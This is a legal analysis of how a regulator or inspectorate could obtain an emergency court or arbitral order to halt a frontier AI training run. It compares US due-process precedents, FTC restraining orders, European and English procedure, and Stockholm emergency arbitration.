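Two years later, Justice Byron White, who had dissented in *Fuentes*, wrote the opinion in *Mitchell* that upheld a Louisiana procedure. W. T. Grant, a chain of shops, claimed that Lawrence Mitchell owed it $574.17 for a refrigerator, a range, a stereo and a washing machine. A judge ordered their seizure without telling Mitchell. But the company had to swear to specific facts and post a bond of $1,125, and Mitchell could demand an immediate hearing at which the company had to prove its case. The questions were also simple, because a judge can learn from documents whether a debt exists and whether the buyer has missed a payment.

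Several justices thought that *Mitchell* had overruled *Fuentes* without saying so. In *North Georgia Finishing v. Di-Chem* (1975), however, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on *Fuentes* again. Di-Chem had frozen another company's bank account over a debt of $51,279.17. A clerk issued the order based on a statement that Di-Chem had "reason to apprehend the loss" of the money, with no facts to support the fear. Di-Chem argued that the *Fuentes* protections were meant for consumers and that two businesses of equal bargaining power did not need them. The Court rejected this argument because a company can also suffer irreparable harm when it loses the use of its money. If an applicant argued that OpenAI or Google was rich enough to absorb a mistake, the company could expect a court to reject that argument too.

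| Case | Who approved the seizure | Evidence | Bond from the applicant | Hearing afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fuentes*, 1972 | Court clerk | A bare claim to the goods | Yes | At trial in Florida; in Pennsylvania, only if someone sued | Invalid |
| *Mitchell*, 1974 | Judge | Specific sworn facts about a debt | Yes | Immediate, with the burden on the shop | Valid |
| *North Georgia*, 1975 | Court clerk | A stated fear of loss, without facts | Yes | No early hearing | Invalid |
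| *Doehr*, 1991 | Judge | Five sentences about a fight | No | Prompt, as the Court assumed | Invalid |

*Doehr* is the most instructive of these for AI, because Connecticut's procedure had some of the right safeguards and still failed. A judge had approved the order, and the Court assumed that Doehr could get a prompt hearing. But DiGiovanni had shown no urgency, and the case depended on who did what in a fight, so even a detailed statement from him would have given the judge only one side.

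An AI halt could resemble either the debt or the fight, depending on the limit the developer agreed to. If the limit is a number, such as a maximum amount of computing power, and the logs reliably record how much was used, the judge can check it much as one checks a missed payment. A limit on "automated self-improvement" is closer to the fight, because people have to interpret the logs to decide whether an AI system was improving its successor or doing ordinary programming, and the developer's engineers will know things that the inspectorate does not. Regulators who expect to need urgent orders should therefore choose limits that a judge can check from a document.

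The shop in *Mitchell* also had a legal interest in the goods it wanted back, while DiGiovanni had none in Doehr's house. A developer pursuing a thief who copied its weights is in the shop's position, while an advocacy group that wants to stop a company from training its own model is closer to DiGiovanni's.

Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result in *North Georgia* but thought the opinion too broad, and he offered a shorter list of requirements. The applicant should post security and show a neutral officer some facts that justify the order. A judge should then hold a prompt hearing at which the applicant has to justify keeping it. Powell also wanted the debtor to be able to free the assets by posting security instead. Security can replace the money in a frozen bank account, but it would not prevent the disaster that someone fears a training run could cause.

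A respondent can also agree in advance to give up its right to a hearing. The sales contracts in *Fuentes* said that the seller could "take back" the goods after a missed payment, but the Court found that this wording was not a waiver. It contrasted the contracts with an earlier case in which two corporations and their lawyers had negotiated a waiver that both understood. An AI developer could similarly agree with an inspectorate that a judge or arbitrator may order a 48-hour halt without notice if the logs show a specified event. Altman's public calls for a slowdown, which Florida cites, fall far short of a waiver because a waiver must at least be clear.

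### Dangers to the public

The exception is widest when officials act to protect the public. On 2 October 1906, Chicago health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they said had gone bad from a cold-storage company. A city ordinance required them to seize and destroy rotten food immediately, without a hearing. The company refused to hand over the barrels, so the inspectors shut down its whole warehouse, which held about $2 million in goods.

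In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the company argued that there was no emergency because frozen poultry would stay in the same condition for three months. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ordinance anyway. Justice Rufus Peckham left it largely to the legislature to decide whether food inspectors should hold a hearing first. He reasoned that someone would have to guard the poultry in the meantime, which would cost money and might fail. The owner could sue afterwards, and the inspectors would then have to persuade a jury that the food had been bad.

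North American Cold Storage v. Chicago (1908) is the best precedent for an official who wants to halt AI work before a hearing. The Court let the city destroy food it considered unfit to eat, which is more drastic than a pause. But parts of the reasoning apply poorly to AI. An inspector can usually tell whether a chicken is rotten, while experts may disagree for weeks about what a model can do. Justice Peckham worried that the barrels of poultry would have to be guarded until a hearing, but this concern has less force if the inspectorate can watch an AI run as it happens and ask for an order when something changes. The Court also relied on the owner's ability to sue afterward. Officials today often have legal immunity, so a developer could not count on recovering its losses from them if the halt was a mistake.

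Peckham thought closing the entire warehouse was "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". The company chose not to press the point, so his view was not part of the ruling, but it is good guidance. An inspectorate with evidence about only one training run has no basis for closing the data centre or stopping the developer from serving its existing models.

Later cases extended the power well beyond rotten food. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the Court allowed officials to seize a vitamin product because they thought its label misleading, though nobody claimed it was a danger to health. The officials needed only probable cause, and the seller could contest the seizure in court afterwards. If a misleading label can justify seizure before a hearing, a credible risk of mass harm should justify a short halt before one.

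In *Fuentes*, the U.S. Supreme Court left these decisions in place and explained them by three features they shared. Each seizure directly served an important public interest, such as collecting taxes, fighting a war or preventing a bank failure. There was a special need to act very quickly. A government official applying a narrowly drawn statute had decided that the seizure was necessary.

Florida's case against OpenAI fits this pattern only partly. Uthmeier is a public official and alleges a public danger, but a general consumer protection law does not specify when to stop a training run, whereas Chicago's ordinance specified exactly what inspectors should look for. The nonprofits are not public officials. An applicant would have a much stronger case under a statute that named the dangerous activity and assigned one agency to judge it.

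### Orders that restrict speech

Courts are much stricter about orders issued without notice when those orders restrict expression. On 6 August 1966 the National States Rights Party, a white supremacist group, held a racist rally in Princess Anne, Maryland, and announced another for the next evening. About 60 state police were present as the crowd grew to 150. The next day, without telling the group, local officials obtained a ten-day order against further rallies. The police had no trouble finding its members afterwards and served some of them at 6:10 that evening.

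In *Carroll v. President and Commissioners of Princess Anne* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside an order that a judge had issued without notice to stop a rally. The Court did not decide whether officials could have stopped the rally after a proper hearing. It held that a judge may not restrict speech without notice unless the applicant shows that it was impossible to notify the other side and let it take part. Maryland allowed the group to ask for a hearing on two days' notice, but by then the rally would have been over. The Court left open whether a judge could issue a very short order without notice when nobody can reach the other side or its lawyers, "or perhaps for other reasons".

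Mosk followed this reasoning in the California farm workers' case. If training or releasing a model counts as expression, an applicant would have to meet the same standard, and fear that the developer might misbehave after a warning may not be enough.

In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article by Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret". Even though the case concerned nuclear weapons, Judge Robert Warren heard both sides before he issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the order was to last for the shortest time possible, with a full hearing set for a week later. The case is one of the few in which an American court has blocked a publication, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States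 v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

Warren then granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Warren reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom of speech, but a mistaken ruling for it could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". MTSU reports that Warren saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details of a bomb to debate nuclear policy. The Atomic Energy Act also allowed the government to seek an injunction against the release of restricted nuclear data.

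An applicant who wants to block the publication of dangerous model weights would probably rely on *Progressive*. The harm of wrongly allowing publication compares with the harm of wrongly blocking it in much the same way, and few people need a model's weights to discuss AI policy. But no higher court ever ruled on the injunction, because the government dropped the case after other publications printed the secret information. The article appeared in November 1979. Similarly, a court could stop one developer from releasing its weights but be unable to keep a comparable model off the internet.

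### Whether a model counts as speech

No US appeals court has decided whether training a frontier model is protected expression. The case for protection starts with older software decisions such as *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A company that publishes weights is also distributing information, which researchers study and build on. Developers make deliberate choices about how a model should answer, somewhat as an editor does, and users have their own interest in receiving its output.

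The opposing argument rests on what the software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, treating the order as a limit on the program's function. This reasoning fits weights rather well, since hardly anyone can read them and people download them mainly to run them. Training is even further from ordinary expression because its calculations happen inside a data centre and may never reach an audience.

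A 2025 ruling gave the sceptics some support. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbots heavily. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. Judge Anne Conway, in a federal court in Florida, was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

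In March 2026 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Lin found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and had probably denied it due process by giving it no notice or chance to respond. The ruling would help a developer that could show a halt was punishment for its opinions, but it does not establish that a training run is speech.

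Under current law, an order to pause training looks like a restriction on conduct, so *Carroll* probably does not apply. It is less clear whether an order blocking the publication of weights restricts conduct or speech. An order barring a chatbot from answering questions on a particular subject would raise a serious free-speech problem. An applicant can avoid some of this uncertainty by giving the developer notice. But even after a hearing, an order restricting speech in advance would face a heavy presumption that it was unconstitutional.

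### Europe

European law reaches a similar compromise in a different way. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. For many years the European Court of Human Rights mostly treated interim orders as outside this guarantee, because they did not finally decide anyone's rights.

The court changed its approach in *Micallef v. Malta* (2009), holding that Article 6 covers an interim order if the dispute concerns a private-law right and the order effectively determines that right, however briefly. A man had complained that his neighbour hung clothes over his courtyard, and a magistrate granted an injunction in her absence. The later complaint to the European court was about an appeal judge closely related to the man's lawyers. The court found that Malta had violated the Convention.

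The court also allowed exceptions in emergencies. When an order will work only if the judge decides quickly, it may be impossible to provide every part of a fair hearing immediately. The judge must still be independent and impartial. Other safeguards can be limited only as far as the purpose of the proceedings requires, and the government has to show why it could not provide them. A European court could therefore order an AI halt without first notifying the developer, but the judge could not have a stake in the result.

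In two decisions of 30 September 2018, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found that regional courts had violated "equality of arms", the principle that both sides must have a comparable chance to put their case. The regional courts had ordered a publisher and an investigative newsroom, without hearing from either, to stop making certain statements. The Constitutional Court accepted that urgent press cases often leave no time for an oral hearing, but held that this did not entitle a court to keep one side out of the proceedings until it had made its decision.

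Under these decisions, the warning letter that German lawyers usually send before going to court can count as a hearing. The letter must make the same complaint as the later application, the applicant must go to court promptly after the deadline for a reply, and the judge must receive any reply. A judge who advises the applicant on how to improve its request must share that advice with the other side. The Constitutional Court has since applied the same principle beyond press cases, to disputes about unfair competition.

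It kept an exception for cases where a warning would defeat the order's purpose, such as freezing assets. Under the German approach, the inspectorate would send the developer the log extract at 02:15 with a deadline of perhaps an hour or two, then give the judge whatever came back. If the inspectorate had good reason to expect the developer to wipe its logs, it could ask for an order protecting them before sending the extract.

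## Getting a court order within hours

A US federal judge can sign an order without notice to the defendant on the day a lawsuit begins. On 14 July 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued Accelerated Debt Settlement, a debt relief company, in Arizona and obtained an order the same day. Three months later a court in Nevada took one day to restrain American Tax Service. The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026) lists both cases.

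These times run from the complaint, and the FTC often investigates for months before it files one. An inspectorate that receives a log extract at 02:00 on a Saturday has to find a legal claim, a witness and a judge within a few hours.

### A lawsuit, and power over the developer

Rule 65 governs how judges issue restraining orders, but it does not make anything illegal. The applicant therefore needs a lawsuit, with a complaint that identifies the law the developer is breaking. The complaint can be short, and lawyers usually file it together with the motion for the order.

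The court must also have power to decide the case. A federal court has it if the claim arises under federal law, if the United States is the plaintiff, or if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. Florida's case against OpenAI went back to state court because the federal court lacked this power. The dispute over which court could hear the case took months, so an applicant in a hurry should choose a court whose power nobody can seriously question.

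A court's power over the company itself is usually easier to show. A company can be sued where it has its headquarters, so a federal court in San Francisco can restrain OpenAI or Anthropic even if the training run is in Texas. The order binds both the company and its staff. A developer with no US presence is much harder to restrain.

### Facts that a witness can swear to

Under Rule 65(b), as printed in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, a court may issue an order without notice only if "specific facts" in a sworn statement or complaint "clearly show" that the applicant will suffer immediate and irreparable injury before the court can hear the other side.

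A useful statement from the inspectorate would give specific facts about this run, which an executive's warning that AI could cause a catastrophe does not. It would explain how the extract arrived, how staff checked that it came from the developer's systems, and which lines show the breach. It would also have to explain what the run could do before Monday that nobody could undo. An inspector could probably draft most of this in an hour or two, but the last part needs an expert who can be reached in time and is willing to swear to it.

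The injury also has to be the applicant's own. A public agency can rely on harm to the public it represents, but a nonprofit has to show how the run would injure the organisation or its members.

The timing requirement gets stricter as hearings get easier to arrange. If the developer's lawyer can join a conference call at 05:00, urgency alone justifies an order without notice only when the harm is expected before 05:00. If the harm is expected later, the inspectorate needs a reason for secrecy to leave the developer out of the call.

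### Giving notice, or explaining why not

The applicant's lawyer must certify in writing any efforts to give notice and why the court should not require it. Judges read this certificate sceptically. Under *Local Rule LCR 65* of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, which covers Seattle, orders without notice are "disfavored and will rarely be granted". In *Coelho v. Alvarado-Gil* (2025), a federal court in California faulted a motion over notice and the applicant's delay. It quoted an appeals court's remark in *Reno Air Racing* (2006) that judges have recognised "very few circumstances" that justify an order without notice.

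Individual judges can be stricter still. The *Standing Order for Civil Cases Before Judge Rita F. Lin* (2024) requires anyone seeking emergency relief to make "every reasonable effort" to notify the other side as early as possible, with no written exception for secrecy. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic against the Defense Department. Another judge of the same court granted the FTC an order without notice in June 2026, so the outcome may partly depend on which judge gets the case.

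The certificate is easiest to write when the inspectorate has actually tried to notify the developer. Its lawyer could state that she rang the developer's legal department at 02:15, emailed the extract at 02:20 and sent the details of the 05:00 call. If the developer does not answer, the judge can still act, and the inspectorate can show that it did not hide the application.

### Reaching a judge at the weekend

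The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which covers San Francisco, asks for a fairly standard set of papers. Under its *Civil Local Rules*, the applicant files the complaint, a legal argument, any evidence, the lawyer's declaration about notice, and a draft order with a date for the preliminary injunction hearing. The lawyer should then call or email the courtroom deputy, the clerk who works with the assigned judge.

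A new case may not have a judge yet, so the court's chief judge designates a General Duty Judge to handle matters that have no assigned judge or whose judge is away. If the duty judge is unavailable, the clerk gives the case to any judge who is free. Lawyers who file at the weekend must follow separate instructions in the court's electronic filing system.

The neighbouring U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, which sits in Sacramento and Fresno, publishes more detail about after-hours motions. Under its *Motion for Temporary Restraining Order (TRO) Procedures*, the judges learn of such a motion as soon as possible but normally deal with it on the next business day. For the inspectorate that would be Monday morning, by which time the court could hear both sides anyway.

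A lawyer can use the court's faster route by certifying that, unless a judge acts before the next business day, imminent harm will occur or the court will lose its power over the case. The certification falls under Rule 11, which lets courts punish people who file claims without a reasonable factual basis. Certifying imminent harm is therefore uncomfortable for a lawyer whose own client thinks nine in ten such alarms are false. She could more easily certify that evidence will disappear over the weekend, if she knows that the developer's systems overwrite their logs every day.

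A court that hears a request within hours may still refuse it. In April 2020 plaintiffs challenged Santa Clara County's closure of gun shops during the pandemic. *Order Denying Temporary Restraining Order* (2020) refused them a temporary restraining order the same day and scheduled a hearing on a preliminary injunction instead. An inspectorate could expect the same response if its evidence is weak, and it would lose little by waiting if the hearing were on Monday.

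A judge who grants the order must state on it the date and hour of issue, the injury, why the injury is irreparable and why the developer was not given notice. The hour matters most for a very short halt, because engineers need to know when they may restart. The order binds the developer only once it actually knows about the order, so the inspectorate still has to get a copy to someone who can stop the run, even at 05:30 on a Saturday.

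### The four-part test

Federal courts generally apply the same test to temporary restraining orders (TROs) as to preliminary injunctions. The U.S. Supreme Court set it out in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). The applicant must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship between the parties favours it, and that the order is in the public interest.

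*Winter* was about halting a potentially dangerous activity. Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, where at least 37 species of marine mammals live. The lower courts had ruled that a "possibility" of irreparable harm could justify an injunction. Chief Justice John Roberts called that "too lenient" and said the harm must be likely. The Court removed the two restrictions the Navy had challenged, reasoning that the need for trained crews outweighed any harm the groups had shown.

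This is a serious problem for the inspectorate, which thinks there is a 10% chance that the run has crossed the agreed limit. Even a run that has crossed it may do nothing irreversible by Monday, so the harm is possible but not likely. Federal courts in California and other western states may accept "serious questions" about the merits, rather than a likely win, if the balance of hardships clearly favours the applicant, but they still require likely harm.

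One passage in *Winter* helps the inspectorate somewhat. Roberts noted that the Navy had trained with sonar in those waters for 40 years, and that this was not "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects". A frontier training run is closer to that new type of activity. However, he was discussing a law that requires agencies to study environmental effects before they act, so acting without the study is part of the harm. The passage would help much more under an AI law that required a safety assessment before training.

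The Court also deferred heavily to senior naval officers, who had explained why the restrictions would damage their training. An AI developer that supplies the military could submit similar statements, but only if it knew about the hearing. A judge who hears only from the inspectorate may not learn that the run matters to national security until after the order has interrupted it.

### The FTC's order against a subscription business

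The FTC regularly persuades judges to act without notice, so its filings are a good model for another public agency. On 2 June 2026 it filed a 63-page *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) against 15 companies and eight people. It accused them of running a network called Genesis Tech, which sold fitness apps, horoscopes and an ADHD self-help course called Wisey. The FTC alleged that customers who thought they were making a small one-off payment were enrolled in subscriptions they had not agreed to. Five of the products brought in nearly $250 million worldwide between early 2023 and mid-2025.

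The FTC filed its complaint with a motion for an order without notice, supported by a legal argument and sworn statements from customers and investigators. Two days later the court issued an 18-page order under seal, the *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order as Modified* (2026). The FTC announced the case on 17 June, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Cracks Down on Alleged Quarter Billion Dollar Subscription Trap Enterprise* (2026). The defendants could respond at a hearing the next day.

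The judge's findings work as a checklist. An inspectorate would need something comparable for each of them.

| What the judge found in the FTC case | What an AI inspectorate would need |
|---|---|
| The court will probably have power over all the defendants, including companies in Cyprus | A developer with a US headquarters, or one that has agreed to the court's power |
| The defendants probably broke two consumer protection laws | A law or binding agreement that the training run breaks |
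| Continued violations will cause immediate and irreparable harm | Something irreversible that is likely to happen before a hearing |
| The defendants will probably move assets or destroy records unless the court acts first | Specific reasons to expect this developer to delete logs, move weights or publish them |
| The order is in the public interest | Evidence that the danger outweighs the cost of stopping the run |
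| Federal statutes give the court authority to make the order | A statute that lets the inspectorate ask for a halt |

For most of these findings, the judge needed only "good cause to believe" that they were true. The findings are short, and the one about secrecy gives no details about any particular defendant. The FTC gave the details in its filings, so the order's brevity does not mean an agency can get one without supporting details.

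The order banned hidden terms, charges without consent and obstacles to cancellation, and it froze the defendants' assets, but it did not close the business. It also required everyone involved to preserve records and barred the defendants from overwriting old files. Its definition of a document covers server access logs and the systems that programmers use to track changes in code. An AI inspectorate could use much of this wording as it stands. It would need the preservation terms because training systems often delete old checkpoints and logs automatically to save space.

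The order also required any bank or data-hosting company that learned of it to preserve the defendants' money or records. A similar provision in an AI case could cover a cloud provider that holds a second copy of the logs, which would make it much harder for a developer to destroy the evidence.

The case also shows that an order can leave out protections when only one side helps to write it. The original asset freeze did not specifically protect wages. Ten of the 23 defendants later appeared through lawyers and agreed to a *Stipulated Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which gave the individuals among them access to their wages. The other 13 did not attend either hearing, and on 2 July the judge issued a *Preliminary Injunction as to Non-Stipulating Defendants* (2026).

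### Which reasons for secrecy fit an AI developer

The FTC feared that Genesis Tech would hide its money. According to the FTC, the network kept registering new companies in Cyprus and Delaware, opened new merchant accounts to avoid fraud monitoring, and moved its income across borders. If warned, the network might have emptied the accounts from which the FTC hoped to refund customers.

Hardly any of this applies to a leading AI developer. It has a known address, well-known executives and data centres visible from the road, and it could not move 100,000 accelerators over a weekend. An applicant for a halt is also not seeking refunds, so where the developer keeps its cash matters little.

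The fear of destroyed records applies better to AI developers, since an engineer can delete or alter a log in minutes. But the same is true of almost every company that a regulator sues, and if that risk were enough to justify an order without notice, courts would rarely require notice. In *Reno Air Racing*, the appeals court wanted evidence that the respondent, or people like it, had a history of destroying evidence or disobeying court orders. A large developer also has more to lose than a shell company. Destroying evidence to obstruct a federal investigation is a serious crime, and many employees and outside contractors may notice gaps in the logs.

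A developer that learns of the application could send its model weights abroad or publish them before the judge rules, a risk the FTC did not face. This is a strong reason for secrecy if the applicant wants to block a release, because publication would make the order pointless. It is a weaker reason if the applicant wants to stop a training run, because the developer would need another enormous cluster to continue the run elsewhere, and very few companies have one sitting idle.

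The inspectorate would therefore do best to split its application. It could apply without notice for an order protecting the logs and weights, serve that order at once, and invite the developer to a hearing on the halt a few hours later. By then the developer would have little to gain from being warned about the halt.

### The English procedure

English courts take a similar approach with fewer formal requirements. Their rules on urgent orders are in Part 25 of the Civil Procedure Rules, which *The Civil Procedure (Amendment) Rules 2025* replaced from 6 April 2025. The new version moved and renumbered many provisions, but LexisNexis' *Interim and final injunctions* explains that it was not meant to change the law materially. Older judgments therefore still matter, though their rule numbers may be out of date.

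An applicant for an injunction normally gives the respondent at least three days' notice. It may give less, or none, if it reasonably believes there is a good reason. In that case, it should file its evidence and a draft order at least two hours before the hearing where possible. If that is too slow, it can bring a draft order to the hearing and file the rest on the same or the next working day. The court can act before the applicant has started a lawsuit if the matter is urgent or an order is otherwise necessary in the interests of justice. It will normally direct the applicant to start one afterwards. The High Court has a duty judge on call outside office hours.

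Under the 2025 rules, an applicant that cannot give three days' notice must still take steps to tell the respondent, however urgent the case, unless it reasonably believes that secrecy is essential. An inspectorate with no grounds for secrecy would therefore have to telephone the developer at 02:15, even if it was very worried. Hoffmann gave a similar warning in the *Olint* case.

The applicant must also keep a note of what happened at the hearing and give it to the respondent. The note takes little work to produce, and it lets a developer that has just learned of a halt read what the inspectorate told the judge and start correcting any errors immediately. The order must include a date for a further hearing that the developer can attend.

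English judges use a test from *American Cyanamid v. Ethicon*, a 1975 House of Lords decision about a patent on surgical stitches, to decide whether to grant an interim injunction. The judge first asks whether there is a serious question to be tried, which means only that the claim is not frivolous. The judge then considers whether money could later compensate the applicant if the court refuses the order, or the respondent if the court grants it. If money would not clearly be enough for either side, the judge weighs the wider consequences and often prefers to keep things as they are.

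In *Olint*, Hoffmann said the judge should choose the course that seems likely to cause the least irreparable harm if it turns out to be wrong. The inspectorate would find this test easier to meet than the one in *Winter*, because it would not have to show that it will probably win or that the harm will probably happen. A judge may give weight to a small chance of a disaster that nobody could repair. The developer would reply that a 48-hour delay also causes losses, which the inspectorate may be unable to compensate.

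Part 25 also provides for *imaging orders*, which let an independent IT expert copy the contents of a party's computers or online accounts. This could suit the inspectorate better than a halt, because an expert could copy the logs on Saturday while the run continued, and both sides could argue on Monday about how to interpret them.

### Danger without a legal claim

The most common obstacle in an AI case is the lack of a legal claim, which comes up before any of these tests. The applicant may have strong evidence of danger, but if the danger breaches no law or agreement, no amount of evidence will let a US judge find that the applicant is likely to win or give an English judge a serious question to try.

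People with familiar legal claims have a better chance of getting an order quickly. A developer whose former employee copied its weights can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which allows a court to order a seizure without notice in extraordinary circumstances. The FTC can sue an AI company that deceives its customers. It brought such a case against Air AI Technologies, which sold software and licences to resell it, and the company agreed to a preliminary injunction. But these laws deal with theft and deception, so a developer that trains a dangerous model on its own computers and describes it honestly may break neither. Florida and the four nonprofits have had to rely on consumer and business laws that don't specifically address training.

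The legal violation also has to justify the order requested. The groups in *Winter* argued that the Navy should have prepared an environmental study, but the Supreme Court saw no basis for stopping the sonar training while the Navy wrote one, given the credible threat to national security. AI transparency laws have a similar weakness as grounds for halting work. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the state can seek a fine if a developer fails to follow its framework. Officials could cite such a breach when asking for an order, but a judge may conclude that the legislature meant to authorize only fines, not orders to stop training.

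For an emergency halt to be realistic, the law would first have to forbid something a judge can check within hours, such as continuing a run after the logs record a specified event, or using more than a specified amount of computing power without a licence. It would also have to require developers to keep those logs and let the inspectorate see them. Otherwise the inspectorate would depend on leaks, and the judge could not easily tell whether a leaked extract from the logs was genuine.

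The statute should name who can sue and what they can ask for. The FTC's own law is an imperfect model. It refers to granting temporary restraining orders "after notice to the defendant", and the order against Genesis Tech also relied on Rule 65 and other statutes. An AI law should state expressly when a judge may order a short halt before hearing the developer.

The law should also state how much the agency has to prove. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the federal labour board must meet the ordinary four-part test because Congress had not clearly replaced it. Courts would probably hold an AI agency to the same test if its law were vague. Congress could instead allow a halt of up to 48 hours on reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, which would avoid the problem that a 10% risk creates under *Winter*. One objection is that most of the runs stopped this way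 would be lawful. A low standard of proof is easier to defend if the halt is very short and the developer can recover its losses.

An international agreement on AI would usually need a national law before a court could enforce it against a company. The UK needs an Act of Parliament to give a treaty effect in its courts. In the US, some treaties bind courts directly, but many require legislation from Congress. The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent, since it makes the banned conduct a crime and separately lets the federal government sue for an injunction against it. If an AI treaty limited training but did not provide for such suits, an inspectorate would have little basis for seeking an emergency order.

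If the developer agrees by contract to an emergency halt before it is heard, the inspectorate can sue for breach without waiting for a new law. The contract could also specify how the inspectorate must give notice, which court will hear the case and who will answer the telephone at night.

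## Getting an order from an emergency arbitrator

The contract between an inspectorate and a developer could send disputes to arbitration instead of a court. The two sides could then agree on arbitrators who can read a training log. Arbitration also suits parties from different countries that don't trust each other's courts. But an arbitrator has power only over those who agreed to arbitrate, and emergency procedures usually don't let an applicant get an order without notifying the other side, as Wolters Kluwer's *SIAC Rules 2025* explains.

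### The Stockholm procedure, hour by hour

The arbitration institute of the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce (SCC) began offering emergency arbitrators in 2010, before any other major institution. Lowther and Hummelmose (2026) report in *SCC Practice Note* that the institute's staff watch a dedicated email address in the evenings and at weekends. The inspectorate in the invented case could therefore apply at 04:00 on Saturday, two hours after the log extract arrived.

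The application has to summarise the dispute, state what order the inspectorate wants and why, and include or describe the arbitration agreement. The inspectorate must also prove that it has paid €20,000, of which €16,000 is the arbitrator's fee.

Under the rules of the SCC Arbitration Institute, staff must send the application to the developer as soon as they receive it, with no exception for secrecy. By 04:05 the developer may know exactly what the inspectorate suspects, before anyone has the power to order the developer to keep its logs.

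The SCC Arbitration Institute then tries to appoint an arbitrator within 24 hours, which here means by 04:00 on Sunday. The 24 hours start only when the application is complete and the institute has received payment. Payment could be a problem in the middle of a Saturday night, so an inspectorate should arrange it in advance. One recent applicant paid five days before applying.

The five-day limit for deciding starts when the arbitrator receives the case, so here it would end on Friday. The rules allow a faster decision, but the arbitrator must still give each side a reasonable opportunity to present its case. The institute can extend the deadline. In one dispute over a company sale, the respondent said on a Friday that it needed a week to answer. The arbitrator obtained a three-day extension and received the answer by Wednesday.

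The decision binds both sides as soon as the arbitrator makes it. It ends if the emergency arbitrator or the later tribunal revokes it, or when the tribunal makes its final award. It also lapses if nobody starts the main arbitration within 30 days, or if the case has not reached a tribunal within 90 days. An inspectorate that won a halt and then did nothing would therefore lose it after 30 days.

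The quickest decision of the past three years came in a dispute between a Danish company and its former Russian subsidiary. The institute appointed the arbitrator on the day of the application and handed over the case the next day, and the arbitrator decided it four days later. At that pace, the inspectorate would have a decision on Thursday.

### How often applicants succeed

The SCC received 67 applications for emergency arbitrators from 2010 to the end of 2025, or about four a year. Lowther and Hummelmose give the following results for the last seven years.

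| | 2019–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 22 | 11 |
| Granted in full | 8 | 2 |
| Granted in part | 3 | 3 |
| Denied | 10 | 5 |
| Dismissed for lack of jurisdiction | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions within five days | 54% | 80% |

In 2023–2025, decisions came an average of 5.3 days after the arbitrator received the case. Roughly half of the applicants in each period got at least part of what they asked for. There were too few cases to show a trend, and the commercial disputes were about matters such as trademarks, bank guarantees and company shares. The figures are good evidence that the institute keeps to its timetable, but they are of little use in predicting how an arbitrator would treat a request to stop a training run.

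The SCC's rules do not specify a test, so arbitrators have developed one. The applicant usually has to show that it has a reasonable possibility of winning, that it faces irreparable harm, that the matter is urgent, and that the order is proportionate to the harm it would prevent. The first requirement sounds easier to meet than the American requirement of a likely win, and in the nine commercial cases of 2023–2025 only one applicant failed it, on part of its request. But the arbitrator in the Danish case thought the applicant would "more likely than not" win on the central point, and another arbitrator found a breach "likely", so an inspectorate that puts the chance of a breach at 10% should not assume that the standard is lower than the American one.

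Irreparable harm was the hardest requirement to prove. Arbitrators found it in three of the nine commercial cases, and most of them asked whether the main tribunal could later compensate for the harm with money. An applicant in an AI case could satisfy that test fairly easily if it feared the release of dangerous model weights, but it would still have to persuade the arbitrator that the release was about to happen.

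Some of the decisions are useful guides to what an applicant in an AI case should ask for. In the Danish case, the arbitrator ordered the Russian company to stop using ten trademarks, and considered this proportionate because the company could still sell similar products under other brands. The inspectorate could make a similar argument if it asked to halt one run and left the developer free to serve its existing models.

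Another arbitrator refused to stop a supplier from making contracts with new customers, partly because the order would affect those customers, who were not parties to the arbitration. A developer could raise the same objection to an order delaying a product release.

In a dispute about competing businesses, the applicant also asked for an order that the respondents preserve all relevant evidence. The arbitrator refused because the request was too vague to enforce. An inspectorate that wants a developer to keep its logs should therefore name the run, the machines, the types of file and the dates.

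One arbitrator found a request urgent partly because the respondent had threatened to call in a guarantee and would not promise to wait. A developer's written promise to pause until a tribunal could hear the case would weaken an application, just as a voluntary pause would in court.

### When the respondent stays away

An emergency arbitrator can rule against a party that had a chance to take part but didn't. The Russian company missed both online conferences. A man who appeared to be its legal director called in to the first but said he had no authority to act for the company, and an employee objected to the arbitrator's jurisdiction by email. Before considering the trademarks, the arbitrator checked whether the company had known about the case and had enough opportunity to answer.

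An applicant can lose even when the respondent is absent. In another case, a Russian company filed nothing in time, and the arbitrator still refused to order it to stop suing in Russian courts. He thought the standard should be considerably higher than in an ordinary arbitration because he could not change his decision afterwards. That reason is weak, since the SCC's rules let an emergency arbitrator amend or revoke a decision if a party gives good reasons.

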